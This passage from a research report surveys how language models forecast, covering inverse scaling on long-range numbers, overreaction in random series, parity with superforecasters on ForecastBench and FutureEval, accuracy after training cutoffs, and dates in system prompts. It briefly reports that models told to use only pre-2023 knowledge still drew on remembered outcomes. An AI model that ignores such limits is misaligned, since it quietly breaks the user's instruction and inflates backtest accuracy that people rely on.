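A small number of extremely high forecasts could produce both results. The average scores are consistent with this, since three Mistral models had an average CRPS of about 390 to 420 cases, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Grok 4.1 each exceeded 100,000. Removing the three Mistral models also shrinks the measles correlation from −0.40 to −0.20, which is no longer statistically significant.

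For measles, then, carrying trends too far was more typical of the most capable models' worst forecasts than of their usual ones. In the game, overshooting was more common for some quantities. Lee and colleagues report that at the two longest horizons, about half of treasury outcomes fell below the forecast's 10th percentile, when only a tenth should have.

### Recent values in a random series

Forecasters can also rely too heavily on recent data when there is no trend to extend. In the random series described earlier, they overestimate ρ, the fraction of a gap from the average that carries over to the next value. They therefore expect too much persistence in the level of the series rather than in a trend.

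*Behavioral Economics of AI* tested three pairs of models from 2023 and 2024. The researchers generated 100 series for each of six values of ρ from 0 to 1, and showed the models charts of 40 past values. The table compares the ρ implied by the models' forecasts with the true ρ. It adds five-step forecasts to the one-step results given earlier.

| Models | One step ahead | Five steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
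| Larger: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Close to the true ρ | Too high, especially when the true ρ was low |
| Smaller: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Too high, especially when the true ρ was low | Not reported |

The larger models thus showed a bias at a longer horizon that had not appeared in their one-step forecasts. For example, suppose the true ρ is 0.6 and the latest value is 20 points above average. Five steps later, the expected gap is 20 × 0.6^5, or about 1.6 points. A forecaster who perceives a ρ of 0.8 would expect a gap of about 6.6 points.

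When the researchers gave the larger models the exact form of the equation that generated the series, but not the value of ρ, even their one-step forecasts became more biased. Human participants in the original experiment had not reacted this way.

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) repeated the basic experiment with text instead of charts and measured how far a model's forecasts overshot after it revised them. With ρ = 0, where new values contain no information about the future, each additional 10 points of upward revision went with about 4.6 additional points of overshoot. With ρ = 1, the figure was 2.6 points. The model overreacted to new values in every condition, and most strongly at ρ = 0.

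Financial markets provide similar evidence. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) found that GPT-4, when working from price charts, extrapolated recent stock returns more strongly than human forecasters did. It tended to give higher forecasts for stocks that later did worse.

### When models know what they are forecasting

Several of the experiments by Merrill and colleagues gave models unlabeled numbers at the lowest available reasoning setting. The available tests do not suggest that longer reasoning solves the problem, though it might help a model notice that its forecast is impossible. Among the 11 models that reasoned by default in the strategy game, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.56, although with so few models this could be due to chance. The researchers also reran three models with extended reasoning on 300 measles series. Average scores at 16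 weeks, which started at roughly 520 to 630 cases, changed by no more than about 22.

The missing labels seem to matter more. For measles, adding one sentence that said the numbers described a communicable disease moved the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. People usually say what they want forecast, so the results with unlabeled numbers probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, except for hyperinflation.

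In a larger study from November 2026, Lee, Merrill and colleagues tested 24 models, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Their paper, *ForecastBench-Sim*, shares its main title with the June description of the game. They replayed each of eight FreeCiv games 1,000 times from turn 60, which let them compare a forecast with the range of possible futures instead of a single outcome.

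This time, more capable models gave better numerical forecasts. The correlation was +0.59 overall and positive at every horizon, up to 150 turns ahead. The May study had found a correlation of −0.36 at 150 turns.

The choice of questions may account for much of the difference. Of the 300 numerical questions in the November study, 240 are about running totals, such as cities captured or technologies known, which do not normally fall. None is about a treasury, which had the strongest inverse scaling in May. The new result therefore doesn't show that newer models handle declines well, but it does show that inverse scaling is not a general feature of long-range forecasts, even within the same game.

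In the November study, the models usually erred by predicting too little growth. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, when they should have done so at most 25%. Lee and colleagues found the same bias in forecasts for the 1,339 measles state-seasons, where the figure was 82.3% at 20 weeks. In the game, no model beat a simple rule that adds the average change seen in other games to the current value. The rule uses information the models did not have, but the comparison confirms how much growth they missed.

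The November study also included simulated epidemics, this time with the disease's parameters identified in the report. More capable models forecast the number of new infections better, with a correlation of +0.75. The correlation was still +0.67 when the prompt included a planned vaccination of part of the population on day 21, which gave the timing and cause of the change in trend. These forecasts extended only 40 days, compared with 210 in the earlier experiment. The shorter horizon probably doesn't fully explain the different result, because Merrill and colleagues had found inverse scaling in unlabeled epidemics at every horizon from 30 days onward.

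Even with better information, only 7 of the 24 models forecast epidemics without vaccination better than the standard SIR equations applied to the figures in the same report.

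## The view that leaning on the status quo is sound

Many good forecasters treat a preference for the status quo as a skill. Most events that people ask about do not happen before the deadline, so a forecaster who starts from "no change" and moves only for good evidence should beat one who reacts to every headline. Defenders of this view add that language models with access to current information now do about as well as skilled human forecasters who work this way. If they are right, a model that predicts little change over the next month may simply have learned how the world usually behaves.

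### The rule among human forecasters

An early statement of the rule comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest and experiment funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. In 2012 a participant published *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a list of forecasting tools that begins with "Favor the status quo". The contest's questions often came from the news, and people tend to overrate the chance of events they have just read about.

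One question was whether Marine Le Pen would drop out of the French presidential race before April 10, 2012. The participant began with a low probability, since few candidates in such a race give up before the vote, and then looked for evidence of change. Le Pen's party said it was struggling to collect the endorsements it needed. But that problem had kept the party's candidate off the ballot only once before, in 1981, so the participant gave it little weight and scored well.

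The status quo can be a trend, so a forecaster who favors it has to decide what is likely to stay the same. Another question asked whether the United Nations would register more than 250,000 Syrian refugees before April 2013. The status quo was a continuing war, which implied a rising count. The count was growing by 1,000 to 2,000 a day and passed the threshold six months early, yet several of the participant's teammates had given only a 75% chance. The participant also said the rule was no help on a question about whether government forces would take the Somali town of Kismayo.

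Research on expert judgment gives some support to leaning on the status quo. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who later led the Good Judgment Project, collected forecasts from political experts. They struggled to beat base rates on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) recall in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Forecasters can still show skill when change is rare, though. Over horizons of up to 25 years, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move.

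Starting from a base rate also differs from assuming no change because, as with the office-holder, a change becomes more likely over a longer period. Ignoring this can look like respect for the status quo. Tetlock and colleagues describe a common shortcut in which people in effect average the yearly risks, so with a 1% risk each year, they answer 1% for a whole century, when the correct figure is 63.4%.

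Metaculus, a forecasting platform, includes the rule in the standard instructions for its own forecasting bots, which send each question to a language model and submit the answer. Metaculus gives the model today's date and a summary of recent news. The model must then write how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. Metaculus also tells the model that "the world changes slowly most of the time". Any preference for the status quo in these bots may therefore come partly from the prompt, so it is weak evidence about what the underlying models assume by default.

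### How often the answer is "no"

Most tournament questions resolve to "no". In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions, mostly from news articles, about events in the last months of 2025. Of these, 29.1% resolved "yes" and 70.6% "no". The researchers put the "yes" share on Metaculus at about 30% too.

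These figures only approximate how often things stay the same, because some questions are worded so that "no" means a change, such as "Will the minister still be in office in December?" Question writers also choose events whose outcome seems uncertain, so of all the things that could change in three months, probably far fewer than 30% do.

A forecaster who knows only the base rate can get a respectable score. By the formula given earlier, answering 29% to every question written by Bosse and colleagues' system would have given a Brier score of about 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Models that read the results of web research did better, with GPT-5 scoring 0.149 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.134.

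Without research, a model's advantage over the base rate can be small. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models only the wording of questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. On about 1,500 questions that resolved after late June 2025, forecasting the base rate every time scored 0.216. Four Claude models did better, scoring between 0.183 and 0.192. Of two older Qwen models, the larger did no better than the base rate and the smaller did worse.

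No constant answer can score better than the base rate, so models that beat it by a wide margin must be distinguishing some likely changes from unlikely ones.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have been among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, stock prices and counts of armed conflicts. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and are often about one-off events.

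In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the forecasting company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. The p-value for its comparison with superforecasters was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16.

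A p-value this high means only that the data could not distinguish the two. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that the uncertainty ranges overlapped substantially and the results fitted parity better than an AI lead. The evidence was strongest for dataset questions, on which 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in a preliminary table. Looking up past data and calculating base rates helps on these questions, and computers do both quickly. Cassi AI's system also became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

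In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville doubted that language models could compete with the best humans, but he changed his mind in the summer of 2026. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argues that humans often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI system can base almost every part of a forecast on historical base rates. As an example, he cites a system from Preseen, a company he works with, that read election results in Amharic to answer one question.

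### The age of the human baseline

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project and sells superforecasters' services, objected within days in *Not So Fast*. The company pointed out that the superforecasters had answered ForecastBench's questions only once, in July 2024. They had worked largely alone and updated little, although the original project found that teams beat individuals. Meanwhile, the AI systems kept improving and answered newer questions.

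The Forecasting Research Institute compares forecasters who answered different questions by adjusting each score for difficulty, and it acknowledged that this method becomes less reliable over time. It planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in the fall of 2026.

Metaculus runs a tournament series, FutureEval, that avoids this weakness because humans take part in each comparison. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions. Metaculus also selected ten professional forecasters, the "Pros", who answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus used the other questions to pick the ten best bots, then compared their combined forecast with that of the Pros. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the Pros were better.

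| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Not given (p = 0.935) |

For a year, the bots showed no clear progress, and in July 2026 Good Judgment could still cite the Pros' large lead to support its case. Metaculus published its spring results in September, in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026). In December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported an even smaller gap than in spring, one that could easily be due to chance. An outdated human baseline therefore cannot account for the AI systems' progress.

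The Pros still have an edge as individuals. In the summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten in a joint ranking, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Selection matters for the bots as well, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. De Neufville says top human forecasters already use AI for research, so the contest may not be purely between humans and machines.

### The price in the prompt

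ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for each market question, so AI systems may be matching superforecasters mainly by repeating human traders' estimates. Good Judgment cited an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. On ForecastBench's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.9 on market questions. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi AI's system scored 76.6, but three quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored 70.9 or lower.

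Dominus also tested whether luck could explain the difference in accuracy between each entry and the market. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. The comparison was slightly harsh on the entries, because ForecastBench scores them against the market price on the day forecasts are due, and the price in the prompt is ten days older. On past questions, the later price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084.

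Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 without the correction. Dominus considers the uncorrected figures worth reporting because other people had singled out these two entries before the analysis.

This objection does not make the comparison unfair, because the superforecasters had also seen the prices, and some wrote that they relied on them. But because both sides started from a crowd's estimate of how likely the status quo was to hold, parity means that they improved on that estimate by similar amounts.

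Simpler systems score much worse without the market price. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, with and without the price. Their median index was 68.1 with it, still below the copier's score, and 51.5 without it, hardly better than always answering 50%. A good score on market questions is therefore weak evidence of how much change a model would expect on its own.

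Good Judgment also points to a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system only matched the market and, according to its written explanations, relied heavily on market-based estimates. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a 100% chance of a rate cut, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, traders came to expect no more rate rises, but the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right.

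A company that sells forecasts chose these two successes, but they help clarify the rule. In both cases the correct forecast was that the rate would change. The superforecasters held their view of the Federal Reserve's policy steady and did not let dramatic news override it.

### What parity shows about abrupt change

Results from these tournaments rule out a crude form of level persistence, because a system that assumed nothing would ever change could not keep up with skilled humans. If 30% of questions resolve "yes", a forecaster who always answers 2% adds (0.30 − 0.02)², or about 0.078, to its average Brier score. That is a large penalty when leading models score around 0.13 on similar questions.

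Subtler errors are harder to detect, partly because the questions cover short periods. The spring FutureEval questions all resolved between January and May 2026. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used two ForecastBench rounds from fall 2025, and the dataset questions that had resolved covered horizons of 7, 30 and 90 days.

The office-holder in the earlier example has a 3% chance of leaving each month. The table shows how much a forecaster's average Brier score rises if they answer 2% however long the period is.

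| Period | True chance of a change | Added to the Brier score by always answering 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5.9% | 0.0015 |
| 6 months | 16.7% | 0.022 |
| 24 months | 51.9% | 0.249 |

Leaning on the status quo harms forecasts about 160 times as much over two years as over two months. The harm would barely show up in a tournament of two-month questions, though it would ruin a two-year plan.

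The same kind of error is hard to detect from scores on questions where the market price is within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which make up half of ForecastBench's market questions. If the true chance of an upset is 4% and a system answers 1%, its expected score worsens by only 0.0009. The difficulty-adjusted gap between Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters on market questions was about 0.005. A system could therefore understate the risk of upsets by a factor of four on all of these nearly settled questions and keep its rank.

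Most of these questions also require a yes-or-no answer, which can hide extreme errors in numerical forecasts. FutureEval does include numerical questions, and the bot team did slightly better than the Pros on them in spring 2026 (a score of +3.47), but there were only 21. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions in the fall that forecasters answer with a range of values.

Defenders of the status-quo rule can accept all of this. They recommend starting from the base rate, which already rises with the length of the period. They need not claim that success on three-month questions carries over to longer ones. It is also uncertain whether that success carries over to other kinds of question. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander treats parity on traditional questions as established and asks how performance declines on others. He reports that AI systems did significantly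 worse when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. He also says that top human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI.

### Errors that models share with people

Ranking AI systems against humans cannot reveal a mistake that both make to the same degree. Some evidence suggests that they share mistakes. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 Metaculus questions that resolved between 2019 and 2025. The models received each question and its background, but no search results.

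All three overestimated the probability of "yes", by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. To the extent that "yes" meant change, these older models predicted too much of it, and following the status-quo rule would have helped them. Their errors were also highly correlated, averaging 0.77 between pairs of models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data, but removing the questions where this seemed likely barely changed the correlation.

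Spiro then compared the models' average error on each topic with that of Metaculus's human forecasters on questions that resolved before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. A positive number means the forecasts were too high.

| Topic | Models' average error | Human average error before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | +0.249 | +0.250 |
| Society | +0.167 | +0.133 |
| Health | +0.121 | −0.016 |
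| Economics | +0.079 | +0.001 |
| Geopolitics | +0.074 | +0.068 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models learned human biases from their training text, since people made these errors before ChatGPT existed and could not have copied them from it.

Five topics are too few to support that conclusion firmly. The p-value is 0.053, and the result depends heavily on technology, which had only 16 questions from before ChatGPT. Without technology, the correlation falls to about 0.55. For questions that resolved after ChatGPT's release, the correlation was −0.28, but there were only about 60 such questions, and the difference between the two periods was not statistically significant.

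If models learned such biases from human writing, they could match the best human forecasters and still misjudge the same kinds of change that people do. Finding those errors would require comparing forecasts with outcomes separately for each kind of question, with enough questions of each kind to distinguish bias from chance.

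## Does accuracy fall with distance from the cutoff?

If language models treat their training cutoff as the present, their forecasts should get worse as events move further past it. Researchers first found this decline in how well models predict text. Studies of forecasts disagree on whether accuracy declines, and much of the decline that some report seems to come from models running out of memorized answers rather than forecasting worse.

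### Predicting later text

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, studied what they called temporal generalization, a model's ability to handle text from after its training period. They measured it by perplexity, which reflects how much the actual words of a text surprise a model:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words, and pᵢ is the probability the model assigned to word i given the words before it. Lower perplexity is better, and a model that always splits its probability equally among 20 words has a perplexity of 20.

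The researchers trained two models of the same design on equal amounts of text, then tested both on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019. The time-stratified model learned only from documents published by September 2017. The control model's training data included documents from 2018 and 2019 that were not in the test set. Comparing the two models on the same month's documents controls for document length, because some months have longer documents, which raise perplexity for any model.

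The time-stratified model's perplexity was 6% higher on one collection of news, 8% higher on scientific abstracts and 16% higher on a larger news collection. The gap was wider for later test documents, and larger models showed the same decline. *TimeLMs* (Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues, 2022) found a similar decline on Twitter, where a model trained on tweets up to early 2020 did almost 14% worse on tweets from the end of 2021.

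The model's predictions worsened most on names and numbers. Lazaridou and colleagues identified 287 words that were new or newly common in the test period, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The time-stratified model's perplexity was about 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words. It was 695 the first time such a word appeared in a document and 76 the second time, provided the first appearance was still in the text the model could see. Much of the problem was therefore missing vocabulary, and high perplexity on a word like "Novichok" doesn't necessarily mean that the model misjudges how fast the world changes.

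Later text is not always harder to predict. *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that models' performance worsened over time on BBC news but stayed nearly flat on new Wikipedia text, almost all of which covered historical subjects. Scientific abstracts became sharply easier to predict around March 2024. The researchers suspect this is because scientists had begun to write more like chatbots.

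### Forecasts that get worse

Zhu and colleagues also gave models multiple-choice questions from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. GPT-4's June 2023 version correctly answered 60% of the questions that closed before its release, but only 39% of those that closed in the first two-month period afterward. Models that did well on questions that closed before their release tended to lose the most accuracy on later ones.

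This comparison uses release dates instead of training cutoffs, and the models could have seen the answers to many of the earlier questions in training. The later scores are better evidence about the effect of distance. Over the 16 months from May 2023, the same version of GPT-4 scored between 35% and 48% in each two-month period, ending at 36%. GPT-4o, released almost a year later, scored 39% on the final period's questions. Most of GPT-4's drop in accuracy came at once, and being a year older than GPT-4o made little difference to its score.

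*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) is the largest study of this kind. Its benchmark, Daily Oracle, has 31,510 questions that language models wrote from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. About half are true-or-false and half are multiple-choice. The average accuracy of eight models fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on the true-or-false questions and from 58.3% to 51.7% on the multiple-choice ones.

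Some of the decline may be due to harder questions in later years. But because all the models answered the same questions, a harder year should lower accuracy for all of them, whereas passing a training cutoff should lower it only for models with that cutoff. The table shows the yearly change in multiple-choice accuracy, in percentage points, for the five models with known cutoffs.

| Model | Training cutoff | 2021 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 | 2023 to 2024 |
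|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | −6.0 | −2.9 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | −3.9 | −10.4 | −4.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | −3.4 | −5.0 | −7.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | −3.5 | −2.7 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | −3.9 | −1.6 | −1.9 |

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each had their largest drop in accuracy in the first year that fell mostly or wholly after their own cutoff, but the two small models did not. GPT-3.5 then leveled off and was slightly more accurate in 2024 than in 2023, even though its training data were more than two years old. That looks more like a single loss around the cutoff than a steady decline.

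The overall decline overstates how much forecasting worsened, for two reasons. First, Dai and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers. Mixtral, which refused 14% to 28% of the time, ended at 36% on true-or-false questions, below the 50% expected from guessing. Second, when the researchers gave models the article containing each answer, accuracy rose to around 90% but still declined over the years for most models. Finding an answer in an article isn't forecasting, so some of the overall decline must have another source. Dai and colleagues attribute this second decline to outdated internal representations, but later questions may also have been harder to answer from their articles.

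*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), a shorter study, has the same problem. It reports that accuracy fell each month from May to August 2025, but it had only 94 questions for May and 47 for August, and it did not check whether the later questions were harder.

### Forecasts that hold steady

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Introducing FORECAST*, found no systematic decline in accuracy as events moved further past a model's cutoff. They tested 13 models, with cutoffs from December 2017 to December 2023, on Metaculus questions, and accuracy was flat or erratic. But these small, old models had little accuracy to lose. The best of them got only 67% of yes-or-no questions right, and always answering "no" would have done better if about 70% of the questions resolved "no", as is typical on Metaculus.

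*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) split 500 questions about scientific results into those before and after each model's cutoff. On questions that required a written answer, DeepSeek R1 averaged 4.21 out of 10 before its cutoff and 4.24 after it, and a Claude Sonnet model averaged 3.96 before and 3.95 after. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy after the cutoff was 10 percentage points lower for DeepSeek R1 and 5 points lower for the Claude Sonnet model.

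The most detailed evidence of stable accuracy comes from the Polymarket study by Li and colleagues, described earlier, in which models saw only the wording of each question. The researchers scored forecasts on questions that resolved from June 30, 2025 onward and on about 1,500 that resolved by the end of 2024. The table gives the models' Brier scores.

| Model | Earlier questions | Later questions | Change |
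|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.196 | 0.186 | −0.010 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.220 | 0.189 | −0.031 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.211 | 0.183 | −0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.211 | 0.192 | −0.019 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.264 | 0.234 | −0.030 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.231 | 0.210 | −0.021 |

Every model did slightly better on the later questions. The Qwen models are a useful control because, according to the study, both sets of questions came after their October 2023 cutoff. They improved by an average of 0.026 and the Claude models by 0.022, so the later questions were probably easier, and passing the cutoff barely reduced the Claude models' accuracy.

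A stable total can still hide a loss. A standard formula splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability measures how far stated probabilities are from observed frequencies, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the questions and equals the score from always forecasting the base rate. Claude Opus's resolution fell from 0.048 to 0.034. Its overall score still improved, because its probabilities became better calibrated and less overconfident (reliability went from 0.023 to 0.012) and because uncertainty fell by 0.018.

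Li and colleagues found another sign of loss by ranking the questions by trading volume, a rough measure of prominence. On the earlier questions, the Claude models did slightly better on the most-traded third than on the least-traded third, but on the later questions they did slightly worse, a relative swing of 0.019 to 0.045. They argue that prominent events are easy when a model has memorized their outcomes and hard when they are new. However, Qwen2.5 32B showed a swing of 0.032 even though it could not have memorized either set, so something about the questions themselves must explain at least part of the pattern.

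The study's dividing line is also too early for some models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a stated cutoff of January 2026, but only 664 of its 1,152 questions after the dividing line resolved after that cutoff. The researchers did not break scores down by time since the cutoff, but when they left out questions from a period of up to 360 days around the dividing line, scores on the remaining later questions stayed between 0.180 and 0.195.

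### Losing answers without losing skill

These results are easier to reconcile if accuracy before the cutoff reflects both forecasting and recall. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, January 2026) measured how much recall contributes by giving nine models about 470 Metaculus questions, some resolved before all the models' cutoffs and some after. The models' average Brier score was 0.11 on the earlier questions and 0.24 on the later ones. Early forecasts by Metaculus users scored 0.232 and 0.243, so the two sets were about equally hard for people.

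The researchers also compared two models on the same questions, which had resolved in the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before DeepSeek-V3.2's. Both models were told to use only knowledge from before 2023. DeepSeek-V3.2 did better, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204, but it had no advantage on questions that were new to both. Each model's scores worsened abruptly at its own cutoff. The jump therefore occurs because the models don't know the outcomes of questions that resolved after their cutoffs. On earlier questions, they used their knowledge of the outcomes despite the instruction.

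This may also explain why the Polymarket scores show no such jump. The Claude models scored around 0.2 on the earlier questions there, well above the 0.11 in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They probably remembered few of the outcomes, so having no memory of later ones would make little difference to their scores. Many of the Polymarket questions were obscure, while the Metaculus ones came from forecasting tournaments.

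If models lose only recall after their cutoff, their forecasts should stay as accurate. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the quarterly earnings per share of 50 American companies. In the recall test, a model received only the company's name and the quarter. In the forecasting test, it received the financial data and company guidance available just before the quarter began. The researchers had used thousands of dated questions to estimate when each model's financial knowledge ends. They compared results for earnings published before and after that point, with the older Qwen2.5 72B answering the same questions as a control.

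GPT-5.6 Sol recalled 87% of the earlier earnings figures to within a small margin, but only 31% of the later ones. After adjusting for the change in the control model's score, the drop was 47 percentage points. Its average forecasting error also rose, from 0.14% of the share price to 0.30%, but the control model's error rose slightly more on the same questions. The increase therefore reflects later quarters that were harder to predict, rather than forecasts getting worse past the cutoff. The other three models showed the same pattern in their forecasting errors.

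In *FinCutBench*, four models sorted American stocks and funds by expected return over the next month. Their accuracy relative to the control fell substantially after their training cutoffs. Not having memorized the outcomes could explain a drop to the control's level, but the models dropped below it. This result may be due to chance, because it rests on three months of post-cutoff returns for three of the models and six for the fourth. Accuracy did not fall significantly for Chinese stocks and funds.

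Recall and forecasting may not be fully separable, because forecasters use past cases as guides. For each forecast, *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) identified the ten most similar past questions and tested whether the model recalled their outcomes. Forecasts were worse when the model recalled the wrong outcomes. They were also worse when it recalled none, but by much less. If older models are more likely to answer with outdated facts than with "I don't know", their forecasts could suffer too. But the study is observational, and topics with little coverage in the training data may be harder both to recall and to forecast.

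### How much decline to expect

Even a perfect forecaster should become less accurate as its information gets older. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) shows that models' scores on prediction-market questions generally improve as the outcome approaches and more information arrives. Without access to news, a model's uncertainty keeps growing with distance from the cutoff.

The table uses the example of the office-holder with a 3% monthly chance of leaving. It compares the expected Brier scores of two forecasters asked whether that person has left since the cutoff. Neither has any news from after the cutoff. One knows today's date and the turnover rate, while the other assumes today is the cutoff date and so answers 0%.

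| Months since cutoff | True chance of change | Score with the right date and rate | Score when always answering 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 0.029 | 0.030 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| 18 | 42.2% | 0.244 | 0.422 |

Both forecasters get worse, so a decline alone does not show that a model forecasts as if the world stayed frozen at its cutoff. A steeper decline than the one in the third column would be evidence of that. None of the studies above compares models with such a benchmark.

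A better test would use several versions of one model that differ only in when their training data end, like the quarterly Twitter models but able to forecast. Each version would answer the same questions about events after the latest cutoff. No version could have memorized the outcomes, and the questions would be equally difficult for all of them, so any difference in accuracy would be due to the age of the training data.

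That loss of accuracy would still reflect both missing news and a failure to allow for elapsed time. The researcher could separate the two by comparing the probabilities each version gives. For the office-holder, a version whose data ended 18 months ago should give a 42% chance of change, and one whose data ended a month ago should give 3%. If both gave 3%, the older version would be failing to allow for the extra 17 months.

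## Do the date and fresh news repair the forecast?

If models forecast badly only because they lack information, giving them today's date and a search tool should solve the problem. A developer can try to improve the forecast by stating the date in the prompt, supplying news from after the cutoff, or asking the model to work out what has probably changed since then.

In the earlier office-holder example, a model told that 18 months have passed can put the chance of a change at 42%. A news report that names the current office-holder replaces that estimate with a fact. Asking the model what has probably changed adds no information, but may prompt it to do a calculation it would otherwise skip.

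### Dates in developers' prompts

Anthropic's apps give Claude the current date at the start of every conversation. The April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, published in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), put the model's reliable cutoff at the end of January 2026. They say Claude should answer "the way a highly informed individual in January 2026 would" when talking to someone from the current date. If a user asks who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information and acknowledge that it may be outdated. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024) already had almost the same wording for a cutoff of August 2023.

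A model could follow this instruction by reasoning like an informed person from January who learns that it is now December. That person would realize that some officials had left, and could estimate the chance that any one of them had. But the model could also give January's answer and add a warning that it may be out of date. The same warning could accompany a 3% or a 42% chance of change, so readers can't use it to judge how likely a change is.

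Anthropic has sometimes had to give Claude facts as well as the date. According to Willison, the instructions for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was the current president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Without that line, Claude would deny this even though the apps already supplied the date, so the date alone was evidently not enough. Willison attributes the denial to the model's cutoff combined with its knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, which had a later cutoff.

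These instructions cover only Anthropic's own apps, so developers who use its models through the API have to add the date themselves. Google advises developers to state the year and the cutoff when they use Gemini 3 Flash for time-sensitive tasks.

### Changing only the date

In the study of verb tense, a line in the prompt corrected a model's stated year for 94.6% of target years, but corrected the year implied by its verb tenses for only 1.7%. These percentages do not measure forecasts. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) changed the date in economic forecasting prompts and compared the resulting forecasts.

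The two Bank of Russia researchers wanted to know whether economists can trust backtests, which are tests on past events whose outcomes the forecaster isn't supposed to know. They looked for two problems. Lookahead bias occurs when a model uses its knowledge of what happened after the supposed date of the forecast. Context bias occurs when a model knows much more of the background to a past date, such as policy debates and medical reports, than the prompt contains. It won't have that background for dates after its training data end, so its accuracy in backtests overstates its accuracy on future events.

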